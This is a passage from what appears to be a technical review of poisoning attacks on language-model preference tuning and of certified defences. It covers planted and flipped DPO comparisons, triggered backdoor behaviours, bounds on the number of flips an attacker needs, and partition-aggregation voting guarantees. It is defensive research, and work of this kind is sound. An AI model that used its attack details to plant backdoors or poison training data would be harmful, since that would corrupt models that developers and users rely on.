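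A model can also learn a planted label without acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) planted 10% of the comparisons used for DPO. After training, two models preferred the planted answer in 98.7% and 99.6% of those comparisons, up from 6.5% and 1.3%, but they often did not produce such answers to new prompts. Clean comparisons can also undo earlier damage. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), planted demonstrations taught a model a behaviour that the trigger set off over 90% of the time, but DPO on clean data then switched it off.

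### A lower limit for simplified DPO

All these experiments show that some number of altered examples is enough, or that one particular attempt failed. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, proved that below a certain number, every possible choice of flips must fail. Their proof covers a simplified form of DPO with a log-linear model:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\ \propto\ e^{\psi(x,y)\cdot\theta}.$$

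Each answer has a fixed feature vector $\psi(x,y)$ of length at most 1, and training adjusts only the weights $\theta$. Let $v_i=\psi(x_i,y_i^w)-\psi(x_i,y_i^l)$ be the winner's features minus the loser's. The DPO margin is $m_i=\beta(v_i\cdot\theta-b_i)$, where the constant $b_i$ comes from the reference model.

The gradient of the loss on this comparison is $-\beta\,\sigma(-m_i)\,v_i$, and flipping the label changes the gradient to $\beta\,\sigma(m_i)\,v_i$. Since $\sigma(m_i)$ and $\sigma(-m_i)$ sum to 1, a flip shifts the gradient by exactly $\beta v_i$, whatever the weights $\theta$ are.

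Now suppose an attacker wants training to end at particular weights $\theta^\dagger$. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient at $\theta^\dagger$ of the total loss on the original labels, including a small penalty that keeps the weights near the reference model. Training ends where the gradient is zero, so the flipped set $F$ has to cancel $g^\dagger$:

$$\sum_{i\in F}\beta v_i=-g^\dagger.$$

Since $v_i$ is the difference between two vectors of length at most 1, its own length is at most 2, and one flip can contribute at most $2\beta$. Therefore

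$$|F|\ \ge\ \frac{\|g^\dagger\|}{2\beta}.$$

If $g^\dagger$ has norm 2 and $\beta$ is 0.1, each flip contributes at most 0.2, so the attacker needs at least 10. An attacker who accepts a leftover gradient of 0.5 still needs at least $1.5/0.2=7.5$, and so 8. (The loss here is a sum over comparisons. If software reports an average over $N$ of them, one has to multiply its gradient by $N$ first.)

The paper doesn't discuss removals, but the same limit holds for them, because removing a comparison takes away $-\beta\,\sigma(-m_i)\,v_i$, whose norm is also less than $2\beta$. However, this limit is for reaching one exact set of weights, which is a stricter goal than weakening a behaviour. To get a lower limit on support size, an auditor would have to find the smallest norm of $g^\dagger$ among all weights for which the behaviour score is below $\tau$.

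Ten flips are enough only if all ten push in exactly the direction needed. Yang, Xu and Lai also give a stricter condition for when flips point in different directions. Let $\mu$ be the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of the vectors $v_i$. Then $K$ flips can't succeed if

$$\|g^\dagger\|^2>(2\beta)^2\big(K+\mu K(K-1)\big).$$

With the same numbers and $\mu=0.2$, this guarantee rules out attacks that use 20 or fewer flips. With $\mu=1$, the limit drops back to 10. A single pair of near-duplicate comparisons brings $\mu$ close to 1, so duplicates weaken this guarantee as well.

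The bound also helps answer whether the number of flipped comparisons matters or their share of the data. If every comparison appears twice, $g^\dagger$ roughly doubles, and so does the minimum number of flips. Adding data that share no features with the behaviour leaves $g^\dagger$ unchanged. Yang, Xu and Lai cite a related result by Nika and colleagues, in which the number of comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. This is consistent with the 250-document finding, because a rare trigger shares few features with the rest of the data.

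A smaller $\beta$ reduces each flip's contribution, and so protects the model, only if $g^\dagger$ is fixed. The gradient of every comparison also contains the factor $\beta$, so apart from the penalty, $\beta$ cancels from the bound.

### What fails for a full language model

In a neural network, a flip still shifts the gradient by exactly $\beta$ times the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. But this shift changes as the network trains and is not bounded by $2\beta$, so ten flips may do far more than the simple model allows. The loss can also have many minima, and training usually stops before reaching one. Finally, many parameter settings can produce the same behaviour, whereas the proof concerns only one target setting.

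For a reward model with fixed features, the same identity holds without the factor $\beta$, and the minimum is $\|g^\dagger\|/2$. This result limits only how much the reward model changes, and reinforcement learning can turn a small change in reward into a large change in behaviour.

A follow-up by the same researchers shows how careful one has to be with guarantees of this kind. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose discarding the $K$ comparisons whose flips could shift the gradient most, before training on the rest. They prove a limit on how far $K$ flips can then move the gradient away from that of clean DPO. But discarding good comparisons moves the gradient too. In its closed form, their limit is

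$$\frac{K\delta+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_j}{N}+\frac{K\delta}{N-K},$$

where $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots$ are the possible shifts $\beta\|v_i\|$ in descending order and $\delta=s_{K+1}$. For ordinary DPO without any defence, $K$ flips can move the average gradient by at most $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_j$, which is never larger. The closed-form guarantee alone is therefore no reason to use the defence. The case for it rests on experiments, in which discarding helped most when the flips fell on the comparisons with the largest possible shifts.

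### Letting separate models vote

Partition aggregation gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the models work inside. The developer splits the training data into parts by a rule that ignores the labels, trains one model on each part, and lets the models vote on every answer. Each example belongs to only one part, so altering it can change at most one vote.

Suppose 101 models vote on whether to refuse a request, with 70 voting to refuse and 31 to comply. Each altered example can switch at most one vote. After 19 alterations, the vote is still at least 51 to 50 for refusal, but a 20th could make it 51 to 50 for compliance. So no set of 19 altered examples can change the decision.

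Putting all of each annotator's labels in the same part of the data also protects against hostile annotators. Each person then controls at most one vote, so 19 hostile annotators cannot change the decision. With a random split, one careless person's mistakes could reach every part.

Even a unanimous vote of 101 to 0 is guaranteed to keep the same outcome only up to 50 alterations to the training data. A stronger guarantee requires more models, each trained on less data. The guarantee applies only to the models' combined vote, so it does not cover a single model that a developer trains on all the data and releases.

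### Exact certificates against wrong labels

The count of 19 assumes that one wrong label can change any model's vote, which is usually too pessimistic. If each of the 70 models needed five wrong labels to change its vote, the attacker would need $20\times5=100$, and the guarantee would rise from 19 to 99. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, compute how many wrong labels it takes to change each model's vote, then find the smallest total that would change the result.

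These numbers rely on the fact that extremely wide neural networks behave like a simpler kind of model. With strong enough regularisation, the prediction between two classes is the sign of a weighted sum of the training labels, $\sum_i y_iQ_i$. Here $y_i$ is 1 or −1, and $Q_i$ measures how similar training example $i$ is to the test example and doesn't depend on the labels. The best attack flips the labels that contribute most to the current prediction. If the contributions are 5, 3, 1 and −2, the sum is 7. Flipping the first label changes the sum to −3, so one flip reverses the prediction. No retraining is needed, and masking can't occur because flipping one label never changes the weight of another.

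Splitting the training data makes proofs easy, but it can make the models more fragile. On CIFAR-10, a group of 10 such models had a guarantee against at least 219 wrong labels for half of the correctly classified test images, compared with 173 for a group of 1,000. On handwritten digits, the figure was 356 for 12 models and 82 for 1,200. In other tests, a single model trained on all the data often had a stronger guarantee than any group.

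These numbers look surprising beside the networks in *Datamodels*, where 35 wrong labels were enough to flip the predictions for half of the test images. They differ because the certified models are built to resist wrong labels. These models are strongly regularised, which can reduce accuracy, and they use features that another network learned without labels. The proof assumes that nobody has tampered with those features, and the certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. The number of labels a prediction rests on therefore depends on the training method as much as on the data.

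### Guarantees for preference tuning

Ghitu and Wicker (2026) applied partition aggregation to DPO in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They split a set of Anthropic's comparisons into 20 parts. For each of three language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, they tuned one copy on each part and had the copies vote on every token.

With 20 voters, the strongest guarantee covers nine altered comparisons and requires a unanimous vote. Basic voting gave that guarantee for the first token of an answer on 46% of prompts for one model, and on 10% and 23% for the other two. The guarantee against a single altered comparison covered 86% to 95% of prompts, but lasted only about six tokens on average. A more complex voting rule raised the share of prompts with the nine-comparison guarantee to 42% to 62%.

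Guarantees are stronger against one particular bad answer than against any change in wording. Ghitu and Wicker calculated how many altered comparisons it would take to make the group begin with the first token of a given unsafe answer. Seven were too few on 66% to 83% of prompts. An attacker has to spread the same few alterations over many prompts, and when the researchers took that into account, at least 93% of prompts in a batch were safe from nine altered comparisons.

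Voting also helped against far more planted comparisons than any of these guarantees covers. With 10% of the comparisons planted, one attack worked 49% of the time on a single model and 6% of the time on the group.

The drawbacks are considerable. In a separate test that used demonstrations instead of comparisons, Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 copies to choose software tools, with 100 demonstrations for each copy. The group chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before training, and half of its choices were safe from at least 248 altered examples. But answering took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3 seconds. Training only the last three layers of each copy made the group about six times faster but lowered its accuracy to 54%.

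These certificates cover the text that the tuned language models produce. Nobody seems to have published one for a reward model, although the method would work well there. A hundred and one reward models could vote on which of two answers is better, and a result of 70 to 31 would again be safe from 19 altered comparisons. Reinforcement learning needs a score instead of a vote, but the developer could use the median of the 101 scores, once they all share a common zero. Nineteen altered comparisons could then move the median no lower than the original 32nd score and no higher than the 70th. That range is narrow if the models agree closely, but it wouldn't limit how much the language model changes.
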